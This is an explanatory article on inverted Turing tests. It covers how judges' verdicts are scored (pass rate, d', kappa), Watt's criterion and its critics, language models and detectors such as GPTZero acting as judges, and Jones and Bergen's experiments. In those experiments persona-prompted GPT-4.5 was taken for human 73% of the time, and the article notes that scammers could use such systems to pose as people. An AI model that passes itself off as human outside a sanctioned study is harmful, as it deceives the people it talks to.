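# The inverted Turing test: checking whether AI outputs are judged human

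## What an inverted Turing test is and how it is scored

An inverted Turing test is an experiment that focuses on how a judge tells human work from machine work. Researchers collect comparable samples from people and an AI system, such as chat transcripts, forum replies, images or spoken dialogues, then show them to a judge and count how often the judge answers "human". The judge can be a member of the public, a specialist, a language model or a statistical classifier. Social scientists run these tests to find out whether language models can stand in for human participants. Developers use them to test user simulators, which are models that play the human user in practice conversations with another AI system. Other teams want to know who or what can still detect an AI in an online conversation.

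### From Turing's game to its inversion

The name comes from the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as a replacement for the question whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. Turing therefore measured the machine against the error rate in a game between two people, not against a fixed 50%. The paper also predicts that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a right answer after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that the percentage,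 the time limit and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted. In the version most people now have in mind, the interrogator questions one person and one machine. Turing called the players who answer "witnesses", and researchers still use the word for the person or AI system being judged.

Turing treated the interrogator as part of the apparatus, whereas an inverted Turing test studies the interrogator's verdicts. The term now covers two practices. Stuart Watt introduced it in 1996, in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, for a test in which a machine is the interrogator. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a version of this test in which two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were asked for verdicts on 500 finished Turing-test transcripts. In the wider sense, the judge can be a person or a machine, and the experimenters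 want to know whether a system's outputs pass as human. For example, a developer runs this kind of test by asking colleagues to pick out the simulated customers in a pile of chat logs.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI judges by how well they find the human in a pair of conversations. The same verdicts, grouped by the AI system being judged, can also rank those systems by how often they passed as human.

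Researchers use the names for these tests loosely. Rathi and colleagues treat "inverted" and "reverse" as synonyms, and call a test "displaced" when a person reads a conversation that somebody else conducted. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) write "inverse" in *Beyond pass or fail*, and use both people and GPT models as judges, on equal terms. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) call their test "computational" in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* because they replace the human judge with software that measures linguistic differences directly. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) is named for its material, whole Reddit discussions among several users.

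The term "reverse Turing test" needs the most care because people also use it for quite different things. *Turing Test and the Practice of Law* (2020) records its use for a test in which a person poses as the AI. Turing had already considered this possibility and thought that slowness and bad arithmetic would give the person away at once. Others apply the term to CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A computer does act as the judge in a CAPTCHA, but it judges by whether the user solves a puzzle that is hard for machines. CAPTCHA's designers avoided the name because they considered it misleading.

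### Design choices

An experimenter has to decide whether the judge sees one item at a time or a human-AI pair. Rathi and colleagues showed single transcripts and asked for "Human" or "AI", a confidence rating and a reason. With that design, a judge can answer "human" every time. Hager and colleagues used 557 pairs, each with one conversation between two people and one between a person and an AI, and asked the judge to pick the all-human one. *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding assistants with simulated users, also used pairs, with people as judges. Four annotators compared 156 pairs of sessions and picked the session in each pair that they thought came from a real user.

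The judge must label exactly one of each pair "human", so a general tendency to see humans everywhere cannot affect the count, though a preference for one position can. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 strongly favoured whichever answer came first. *SimulatorArena* (2025), another test of user simulators, deals with this by running every pair twice with the order swapped. If the language model acting as judge picks the same position both times, its confidence ratings break the tie.

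Whether the judge asks questions live is a separate choice. The pairs in *Inverse Turing Bench* come from an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which interrogators questioned a person and an AI side by side on a split screen for five minutes. Those interrogators could follow up a suspicious answer, but a displaced judge, who reads the finished transcript, is limited to the questions they asked. Turing test transcripts still contain more clues than most text because the interrogators were trying to identify the AI, and Hager and colleagues warn that ordinary conversations may contain fewer. Forum posts and images involve no interrogator.

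Studies also differ in their choice of judges. Lay judges are easy to recruit in large numbers, and Zhao and colleagues collected one judgment from each of 3,824 people. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) instead used 19 expert annotators to estimate the best that people can do. All were native speakers of the language they judged and worked on language models at master's level or above.

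Machine judges differ in how they are prepared for the task. An LLM judge is a general large language model that gets the question in words, with no training for the task. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of the same outputs it is meant to detect. Pagan and colleagues mixed AI-written replies with an equal number of human messages and trained BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, to sort them. Their measure, which they call detectability, is BERT's accuracy on messages held back from training, averaged over three repetitions. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) tested both a simple classifier trained on labelled sentences and ChatGPT with few or no examples on the same conversations. Commercial detectors such as GPTZero fall in between, since their makers train them to detect AI text in general and not the particular witnesses in an experiment.

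### The scores

The pass rate is the share of verdicts in which a given kind of witness comes out as human. People have a pass rate too, and it is rarely 100%. *PersonaForge* (2026), a system for simulating users, shows why both figures belong together. Annotators judged its simulated users human 72% of the time, which sounds like a modest success until one learns that real users managed only 75%. (There were just 16 transcripts of each kind, so neither figure is precise.)

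Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. When judges see items singly and human and AI items are equally common, it follows from the two pass rates:

$$\text{accuracy} = 50\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{human pass rate} - \text{AI pass rate})$$

For *PersonaForge*, the three-point gap gives an accuracy of 51.5%, close to the 51.6% it reports. The calculation is simpler when the judge has to pick the human from a pair. Each time the judge picks the AI is an error, so the AI's pass rate is 100% minus the judge's accuracy. The simulated users in *SWE-Together* had a pass rate of 46%, so the annotators were right 54% of the time.

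Chance level is the accuracy of a judge who guesses. It is 50% for pairs, and also for single items when half of them are human. When the mix is unequal, 50% is not a meaningful benchmark. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used 61 human and 239 AI-written chat messages in German, so a judge who always answered "AI" would be right about 80% of the time. Laubrock therefore relied on measures that do not reward that strategy.

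An accuracy well below 50% also shows that the judge can tell the two sources apart, but is labeling them the wrong way round. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates the users of coding assistants, therefore reports a "Turing distance", the gap between the judge's accuracy and 50% in either direction. One of the simpler simulators in its comparison had a distance of 42.2 on single replies. This means the judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, picked the real user in either about 92% or about 8% of comparisons, but the distance alone does not show which.

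Accuracy also mixes up two properties of a judge that psychologists have long kept apart: the ability to separate two sources, and a leaning towards one answer. Signal detection theory gives each its own number. Take $H$, the share of AI items that the judge calls AI, and $F$, the share of human items that the judge wrongly calls AI. Convert each into a z-score, its position on a standard normal curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. Then

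$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero for a judge who cannot tell the sources apart and negative for one who gets them backwards. The criterion, $c$, measures answer bias and is positive when the judge leans towards answering "human" and negative when the judge leans towards "AI". When judges compare a pair, the same formulas apply to the answers "first" and "second", and $c$ measures the preference for a position. A share of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z-score, so researchers move such values slightly away from the extreme. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which had people identify AI teammates, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. It also let participants answer "not sure" and left those answers out of $d'$.

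Laubrock explains that separating $d'$ from $c$ matters because a judge's habit of answering "human" applies to all texts alike, so it changes $c$ but not $d'$. Such habits are common among machine judges. When *Human or Machine?* (2026) had nine AI models listen to spoken dialogues, several labelled most of them human, and one labelled most of them machine. The distinction also helps to show whether training works. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course in which analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. Their $d'$ rose by 0.36 while $c$ hardly changed, which indicates that they had become better at telling the images apart and had not just learned to answer "AI" more often, as the imbalance might have taught them to do.

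### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose two judges each read 100 human texts and 100 AI texts, one at a time. The numbers are invented.

| | Lenient judge | Even-handed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts judged human | 95 | 60 |
| AI texts judged human | 75 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| AI pass rate | 75% | 40% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Answer bias ($c$) | 1.16 | 0 |

Both judges are right 120 times out of 200, and in both columns the AI's pass rate is 20 points below the humans'. The AI passes much more often with the lenient judge than with the even-handed one because the lenient judge passes nearly everybody, so the AI's pass rate is misleading without the humans' pass rate for comparison.

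Accuracy hides a real difference in skill between the judges. The lenient judge answers "AI" only 30 times and is right 25 times, while the even-handed judge answers "AI" 100 times and is right 60 times. This explains the gap in $d'$. Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts. If the judges had the same habits but saw 20 human texts and 180 AI texts, the even-handed judge would stay at 60% accuracy and the lenient one would drop to 32%.

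Sensitivity also has a limitation, which is that it does not show how often AI texts pass as human. A suspicious judge who passes 25 of the human texts and 5 of the AI texts has an accuracy of 60% and a $d'$ of 0.97, the same as the lenient judge, but the AI's pass rate is 5% instead of 75%. Anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot will pass as human with a particular audience therefore needs the pass rate.

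The pass rates would change again if judges saw the texts in pairs, one human and one AI. The usual assumption behind $d'$ is that the evidence in human and AI texts follows two normal curves of equal width. If so, a judge with no preference for either position picks correctly with probability $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ converts a z-score back into a share. The lenient judge would be correct 75% of the time and the even-handed one 64%, which gives the AI pass rates of 25% and 36%. The lenient judge, who looked easier to fool before, is therefore harder to fool with pairs.

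### Three views of what a score means

People who agree on how to calculate a score still disagree about what it is evidence of. Some treat it as evidence about the judge, specifically how well the judge's idea of a human matches the people and machines being tested. Others hold that people, especially experts, should decide, because the point of humanlike output is how it seems to human readers. Advocates of trained classifiers reply that readers miss real differences, and that accuracy on unseen examples better approximates the statistical distance between human and machine output.

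## The view that the test measures the judge

Stuart Watt inverted the Turing test because he thought the ordinary version depends too much on the interrogator. People are always deciding whether the things around them have minds, without any theory of what a mind is. Watt called this faculty naive psychology. *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* treats it as an evolved ability to predict and understand other people's behaviour, and as a source of bias in anyone who judges a machine. Watt's doctoral thesis, *Seeing things as people* (1998), sets out the argument at length and includes a chapter on the inverted test.

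### Why Watt put a machine in the judge's seat

According to Watt, people who want to know whether something has a mind quickly check how similar it is to themselves. He admits that this is poor logic and claims only that people do it. As evidence he cites a 1993 experiment by Eddy and colleagues, in which people credited animals with mental states roughly according to the animals' rank on a supposed evolutionary ladder. Watt compares the experiment to a very short Turing test in which the judge can see the candidate but has no time to interact with it.

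Turing had the players type so that appearances would not influence the judge. Watt doubted that this solved the problem. People in his day expected to find a dumb machine at the other end of a teleprinter, so the equipment itself biased their verdict. He also expected the opposite mistake, because people readily attribute minds to things that lack them. On this account, a Turing test verdict depends partly on the judge. Watt even suggested that intelligence might be a joint property of a system, its observer and their interaction.

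Watt thought an ordinary Turing test could, given enough time, reveal whether a machine has naive psychology of its own. Understanding a love sonnet takes some grasp of people's feelings, and readers can tell from print alone how well Jane Austen understood people. A giant table of prepared replies could fake the ability in principle, but Watt cites estimates that it would need between $10^{50}$ and $10^{120}$ entries. He worried more about the interrogator, because someone who attributes minds to almost anything may never notice that the machine lacks the ability. If the machine does the judging, experimenters can see directly what it credits with a mind.

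The inversion also corrects what the sociologist Harry Collins called "interpretative asymmetry". People make sense of a machine's clumsy replies by filling in what it must have meant, but machines could not do the same for people. In the inverted test, the machine is the judge, so it has to try to interpret people's replies in this way.

### What counts as a pass

Watt's 1996 article gives a criterion with three parts, which Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000), in *Turing Test: 50 Years Later*, quote in full. It comes to this:

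| The machine has to judge | To pass, it must |
|---|---|
| Two humans | fail to tell them apart |
| A human and a machine that can pass the normal Turing test | fail to tell them apart |
| A human and a machine that a human observer can tell apart in a normal Turing test | tell them apart |

The thesis words the middle row differently, requiring the machine to be unable to tell a human from a machine "of the same class as itself". That works only if machines of its class can pass the ordinary test. If they cannot, people can spot them, so the bottom row requires the judging machine to spot them too, which the middle row forbids. Later experimenters have used the article's wording, which avoids this contradiction.

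The thesis also sums up the criterion as powers of discrimination "equivalent to those of a human". This could mean the same accuracy or the same verdicts on the same cases. Watt meant more than accuracy, since *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) quotes his demand that the machine show "the same regularities and anomalies in the ascription of mental states" as a person. If nine people in ten take a certain chatbot for a human, a machine that passes Watt's test should usually make the same mistake, whereas a good AI detector should still call it an AI.

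Watt saw a problem with machines judging their own kind, since a machine might recognise a copy of itself through some "special direct access". He compared this to an interrogator whose identical twin is one of the players and who can ask about eye colour. He proposed choosing participants so that nobody has this advantage.

### Two objections from 1996

The cognitive scientist Robert French replied that a simple, mindless program could pass by relying on what he calls subcognitive questions. These draw on associations that people build up over a lifetime and could not easily put into rules. Examples include whether freshly baked bread smells nicer than a freshly mowed lawn, how good "Flugly" is as a name for a teddy bear or for a glamorous actress, and how good dry leaves are as hiding places. People answer such questions at once, and those who share a culture tend to answer alike.

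French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, explains how to turn such questions into a test. The interrogator writes a long list of them, surveys a large random sample of people with it, and records the distribution of answers. Both candidates in the Turing test then answer the same questions, and the interrogator identifies as human the one whose answers are statistically closer to the survey results. Saygin and colleagues, in their account of the 1996 reply, point out that a computer can do all this with the list, the survey results and a small statistics routine.

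Watt had anticipated this kind of objection. He argued that simulating a failure to tell candidates apart is trivial, but that simulating a human level of success seems to require the same background knowledge that people have. French's program gets that knowledge ready-made from survey respondents, and so shows that a judge doesn't need naive psychology to pick out humans.

Whether the program would meet Watt's criterion depends on the interrogators it is compared with. French assumes a rigorous Turing test, in which the interrogator has subcognitive questions and survey data. He argues that no machine that hasn't lived a human life could pass such a test, so the program and the interrogator would agree. Ordinary interrogators have no survey data, so the program would catch machines that fool them, which the middle row of the criterion rules out. French also accepts that the program could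 fail people from other cultures or with disabilities, because their answers would differ from the survey, whereas a human judge can make allowances for a foreigner.

The program also depends on machines being unable to imitate the survey answers. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2002) argued that a program with no body could answer such questions. Turney's program estimated associations from how often words occurred together on 350 million web pages. French disputed that it worked, even on simple examples. If a machine learned to answer as people do, the survey method would no longer detect it. Under Watt's criterion, that would not necessarily be a flaw in the method, since the machine might well fool people too.

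The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that the inverted test is redundant because the ordinary test already entails it. French made a similar argument. An interrogator in an ordinary test can ask anything, and so can test any aspect of the candidate's judgment. For example, the interrogator could paste in two transcripts, ask the candidate which witness is human, and compare the reply with what people say.

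Watt concedes that a critical interrogator with unlimited time should normally be able to detect naive psychology or its absence, but he doubts that people can be that critical in practice. Experiments with language models support his doubt. In the 2025 study by Rathi and colleagues, most people who read GPT-4o's conversations took it for human when it had a suitable prompt, yet when the same model acted as judge, its verdicts matched people's poorly. Five minutes of questioning had not revealed this difference.

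Bringsjord also questioned Watt's standard. He thought naive psychology was weakening in many people, himself included, and that programs able to write like humans would eliminate it. If so, the habits a machine has to match will change as people get used to AI. Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes accepted much of what Watt wrote about naive psychology but wanted AI researchers to give up imitation games, inverted or not.

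### Language models as readers of transcripts

Cameron Jones and colleagues, a group that began at the University of California, San Diego, have run three studies with machines as judges. In the earliest, from 2024, Rathi and colleagues selected 500 transcripts, half with human witnesses, from more than 6,000 conversations in an earlier Turing test. The live interrogators had been right about these transcripts 64.8% of the time. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%, while 109 students who read the same transcripts were right 48.6% of the time.

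GPT-4 mostly labelled the witnesses the wrong way round. It judged real people human only 34.8% of the time and, given its accuracy, must have judged the AI witnesses human about 62% of the time. These rates give a sensitivity ($d'$) of about −0.7 and almost no bias towards either answer. Both models misjudged witnesses built from language models like themselves, but they identified ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple keyword rules, as a machine every time.

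Watt's worry about special access was not borne out in this experiment, since GPT-4 did not recognise its own output. Rathi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reproduce human writing may lack the fine-grained representations needed to tell its own output from the original. Another possible explanation, which the experiment does not test, comes from Watt's account of people. If judges treat similarity to themselves as a sign of a mind, a language model that does the same would favour other language models.

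Accuracy alone cannot settle whether a machine judges as people do, so the study also counted how often judges gave the same verdict:

| Judges compared | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and live interrogators | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 and live interrogators | 44% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 69% |
| Students and live interrogators | 55% |
| Students and GPT-4 | 56% |
| Students and GPT-3.5 | 53% |

GPT-4 answered "human" about half the time, so it would agree with an unrelated judge on roughly half the transcripts, but it agreed with the interrogators less often than that. It agreed with the psychology students who read the transcripts as often as the interrogators did. This is weak evidence that it judges well, because the interrogators and students barely agreed with each other. The interrogators had come to the game through social media, and the two groups may have had different ideas of what an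 AI sounds like.

GPT-4's verdicts also depended on what else it had read. In the main experiment it saw each transcript on its own, whereas each student read 50 in a row. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a random 50 in a row and let it see its earlier verdicts, without telling it which were correct, its accuracy rose to 58%. It no longer mislabelled most of the witnesses, but 29 correct out of 50 could easily come from guessing, so the result is not good evidence that it had learned to tell them apart.

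The 2025 study repeated the experiment with participants from one population. Undergraduates at the same university played 616 games, and 50 other students then read 50 transcripts each. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, judged the same transcripts. The last two columns of this table show sensitivity and answer bias, calculated from the pass rates.

| Judge | Humans judged human | AIs judged human | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
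|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 71% | 40% | 64% | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Displaced readers | 73% | 47% | 60% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 75% | 49% | 0.73 | 1.04 |

Rathi and colleagues conclude from the accuracy figures that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the difference between human and machine behaviour. The pass rates suggest a different explanation. GPT-4o separated the two kinds of witness about as well as the displaced readers did, and the gaps in $d'$ are too small to rank the three judges. GPT-4o differed in how readily it answered "human", which it did for 81% of witnesses. This lowered its accuracy because 395 of the 616 witnesses were AIs. A judge who answered "AI" every time would have been right 64% of the time, the same as the live interrogators.

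GPT-4o still falls short of Watt's standard, because he wanted a machine to attribute minds to others as readily as people do, and no more readily. Watt had worried that people do this too readily, and in this case GPT-4o did it far more readily than they did.

### Agreement as a score

Raw agreement can mislead when judges favour one answer. Two judges who each answer "human" 81% of the time, with no regard to the transcripts, will agree on 69% of them. The 2025 study therefore reports Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by chance:

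$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and $p_e$ is the share expected if judges gave each answer at their usual rates but independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.43 between displaced readers and live interrogators, and 0.54 among the displaced readers. It was 0.20 between GPT-4o and the live interrogators, and 0.27 between GPT-4o and the readers' consensus.

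People who agree only moderately with each other make an awkward standard. Rathi and colleagues doubt that matching any particular person's verdicts means much, since people seem to reach them for different reasons. A better test is whether the machine agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, and GPT-4o does not, at least for these students. The choice of people also matters, although Watt specified only "a human observer." Displaced readers and live interrogators agreed 55% of the time when they came from different populations and 68% when they came from the same one.

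Watt's criterion also doesn't cover the witnesses that fool about half the people who meet them. GPT-4o met the criterion for witnesses at both extremes. It identified ELIZA as a machine 84% of the time, close to the displaced readers' 88%, and the AI witness that most often fooled the readers also fooled GPT-4o. A score based on agreement covers the witnesses in between as well, because it compares verdicts case by case.

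Judges' reasons are less useful than their verdicts. Both people and GPT-4o mentioned unnatural responses, a lack of personality, and tone. GPT-4o put more weight than people did on politeness and perfect grammar as signs of AI, and on humour and informality as signs of a human. GPT-4o also sorted the reasons into categories, which is not ideal. Overall, it gave much the same reasons as people but reached different verdicts, so humanlike explanations are weak evidence of humanlike judgment.

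### Language models as interrogators

*When machines judge humanness* reports an experiment in which seven language models, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, chose their own questions. In each test, a model asked up to ten questions of a hidden participant, who was either a person or another language model. The models asked 1,714 questions in 238 tests.

The models identified an AI as an AI in only three of these tests. On average, they gave AI participants a 0.88 probability of being human, compared with 0.78 for real people. The order matters more than the high values, because a general tendency to rate participants as human would explain high ratings for everyone but not higher ratings for AIs than for people. GPT-4 had also rated AIs above people in 2024.

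Some of the models' questions were about the mind, with 14% on emotions and feelings, 13% on memory and 11% on behaviour. Claude's questions were more often about mind and reasoning, Gemini's about abstraction and creativity, and ChatGPT's about social and emotional life. The most common justifications for the models' verdicts were the authenticity of the participant's personality (26%) and the truth of the emotions expressed (25%). Human participants found the questions moderately hard and fairly relevant.

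A question about feelings does little to help a judge who cannot tell a typical human answer from a fluent imitation. French's interrogator surveys people beforehand and compares each answer with the distribution of their responses. The language models could compare answers only with their own predictions of what a person would say, and other language models matched those predictions better than people did. This agrees with the 2024 finding and suggests that the problem in that study did not come only from reading other people's interrogations.

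These figures are not a score on Watt's test, which would require human interrogators' verdicts on the same participants. People may also have rated the AIs as more human than the human participants. If so, the models' error would be the kind of anomaly that Watt wanted a machine to share.

### Judges that do better than people

By 2026 the best machine judges were well ahead of people. Hager and colleagues report these accuracies, among others, on the 557 pairs in their benchmark:

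| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPTZero, witness's messages only | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 55.1% |
| Live human interrogators | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% |

Hager and colleagues raise the possibility that part of the improvement comes from familiarity. The strongest judges are newer than the models used as AI witnesses (GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and a Llama model) and may have seen text from them in training. More reasoning hardly helped, as Opus 4.6 scored 77.6% without any.

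GPTZero is the best judge in the table for someone who wants to detect AI, but its high score is a failure under Watt's criterion. The human interrogators judged 54.6% of the pairs correctly, so a machine that judged exactly as they did would also score 54.6%. GPTZero scored far higher, so it must often have disagreed with them. Even if it was right every time they were, it agreed with them on at most 65% of pairs. The maximum for Opus 4.6 is 77%. According to Hager and colleagues, Watt thought that better-than-human performance could be a sign of a different kind of intelligence with greater powers of discrimination.

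Matching human accuracy doesn't prove that a model judges as humans do. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was within a percentage point of the human interrogators', but two judges with those scores could agree on anywhere from 10% to 99% of the pairs, depending on how many of their mistakes were the same. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 show one sign of sharing human mistakes. Like the human interrogators, and unlike GPTZero, they did much worse on AI witnesses told to play a laid-back student.

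GPTZero's success counts against treating accuracy as a measure of understanding minds. Hager and colleagues class it among detectors that work from the probability of each word. Language models tend to produce words to which other language models assign high probability, and the detector can look for this pattern without working out what the witness believes or feels. DistilBERT, a small language model, provides similar evidence. After training on labelled conversations from the benchmark, it reached 78.5% accuracy on conversations held back from training, about level with Opus 4.6.

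Cruder statistics had already shown some of this in 2024. Rathi and colleagues tested a measure of whether small changes to a message make it less probable, and it classified 69% of their 500 transcripts correctly, more than the live interrogators had. They chose the cut-off using the same transcripts, which inflates the result. DetectGPT, a detector built on the same idea, scored 46.3% on the 2026 pairs.

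French described a mindless program that could do the judge's job, and GPTZero is a working example. Hager and colleagues conclude that its performance calls into question whether the inverted test measures theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. A judge could reach a correct verdict by understanding people, but a detector can reach the same verdict from word probabilities.

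That shortcut works poorly on ELIZA, whose replies come from hand-written rules and lack the statistical pattern GPTZero relies on, however mechanical they seem to a reader. GPTZero picked the human in only 59% of the 61 pairs with ELIZA, close to guessing, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right every time. Hager and colleagues describe GPTZero as more of an LLM detector than an AI detector. It fails Watt's criterion both because it detects machines that people mistake for humans and because it often misses ELIZA, which people usually recognize as a machine.

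This defends Watt's criterion against the GPTZero example but not against French's general objection. A developer could train a classifier on people's verdicts instead of the correct labels, so that it learned to be fooled by the same witnesses as people are. Such a classifier might agree closely with people about familiar chatbots without having any concept of a mind. Unfamiliar kinds of witness would make the test harder, because a judge that had only memorised the habits of known systems could not use what it had memorised.

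## The view that people, and especially experts, should decide

Some people hold that a difference no reader can notice may not matter when the outputs are meant for people. A detector such as GPTZero can pick out AI text from word probabilities that no reader perceives. But if a company builds a simulated customer for trainees to practise on, and they react to it exactly as they would to a real customer, an odd pattern of word probabilities doesn't harm the training.

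Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe the Turing test as a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a system can take a person's place in a conversation without the other person noticing. They care about this because such a system could take over work that consists of short conversations, and scammers could use it to pose as real people. Both outcomes depend on what the other person believes, so a detector that this person never consults makes no difference.

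For some texts, it may not matter if readers can tell that AI wrote them. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review of 30 studies, Ramos (2026) argues that selectors for medical training should value applicants' personal statements only for verifiable facts about the candidate, since polished prose already favoured people who could pay an editor.

### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen's experiment, which supplied the conversation pairs for *Inverse Turing Bench*, is the best-known test of substitutability. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as a witness and four as an interrogator who questioned a person and an AI side by side. The software delayed the AI's replies according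 to their length, and participants weren't told between rounds whether their guesses were right.

The main AI witnesses were GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each tested with two prompts. The plain prompt instructed the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included recent news and facts that participants would know, such as the current psychology courses. The persona prompt also instructed it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o with the plain prompt and the chatbot ELIZA served as baselines. The table gives the pass rates from 1,023 games.

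| AI witness | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not all guessing. They could spot a weak machine, but could not reliably identify the person when the other was a model with the persona prompt. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 new Prolific participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 passed in 59% of its games and Llama in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA.

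Across all games, students correctly identified the human 61% of the time, compared with 47% for Prolific participants. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on common ground, such as the latest slang or where to eat on campus. Students also asked more logic and maths questions, but they were more accurate with almost every kind of question. Even so, when GPT-4.5 had the persona prompt, they usually picked it as the human over a fellow student.

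### More human than people

A machine can beat people at seeming human because, according to Jones and Bergen, interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AIs behave. A machine can win by behaving more like the interrogator's idea of a person, or less like their idea of an AI, than a real person does. The human witnesses talked as they normally would or as they thought best, whereas the researchers had picked the machine's persona prompt because it did best in a trial of five prompts and seven models.

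Interrogators' remarks support this explanation. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they gave reasons, they most often mentioned the witness's style of language (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many who chose ELIZA did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Interrogators also tended to be right when their reason was that a witness didn't know something an AI should know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won because they made mistakes as a human would.

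A Finnish experiment shows how a mistaken idea of AI misleads judges. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle in Finnish, which is less common in training data than English and has an everyday form quite different from the written one. Each of 36 judges questioned a person and the model in writing, giving a provisional verdict after each pair of answers and a final one at the end. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 too unsure to count either way.

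Segersven and Henttonen also grouped the 178 provisional verdicts by the judge's reasoning, and scored each group as the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones. Verdicts that relied on language scored −0.35, mostly because judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They knew the language well but were wrong about how the model would use it. Verdicts that relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, scored 0.14. Verdicts that relied on what language models are known to do well or badly scored highest, at 0.29, but there were only 24 of them, so this could be luck.

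People disagree about whether a machine passes if it is judged human 73% of the time. Turing's standard was the error rate in his game between a man and a woman, and a machine that exceeds it has presumably passed. Jones and Bergen count 73% as a pass. They point out that if two people competed as witnesses, one might keep winning because of their personality or manner, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

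But if the test is meant to show that judges cannot tell two sources apart, 73% is a failure, as Jones and Bergen acknowledge one might argue. The interrogators' choices were far from random, so they noticed a difference in the conversations and misread it.

The better reading depends on the purpose of the test. For anyone worried about impersonation, 73% is worse than 50%. For a researcher who wants to replace human participants with simulated ones, 73% is a warning that the model behaves as people expect humans to behave, not as the real participants did. The argument that people vary does not help this researcher much, because a thousand simulated participants who all have the same unusually convincing manner are not a realistic sample of the population, even if some real people have that manner.

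### Lay judges of finished text

Jones and Bergen's interrogators could ask whatever they liked. In most studies of lay judges, participants instead read finished text, and their accuracy is typically between chance and about 70%.

*The Collective Turing Test* paired real Reddit discussions with AI-written ones that replied to the same post and had the same length and structure. The models were told to behave like Reddit users but were not given a persona. In 1,205 judgments, 203 participants picked the human discussion 61% of the time. They were right more often when the AI discussion was written by GPT-4o (66%) than by Llama 3 70B (56%), possibly because Llama is less polished and Meta may have trained it on social media. Longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge.

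The researchers then analysed the clues named by the 58 participants who had been right at least 80% of the time. About half of the comments mentioned tone, especially a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour, and a fifth mentioned formality. But these participants were probably not especially skilled. Each person judged about six pairs, and if everyone in the study had the same 61% chance of being right, about a quarter would still get five or six correct, close to the observed 29%.

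Some of these comments also described AI replies as too long, although the models were told to match the human word counts. The researchers suspect that the models conveyed less in the same number of words. If so, the participants noticed a real difference but mistook it for a difference in length.

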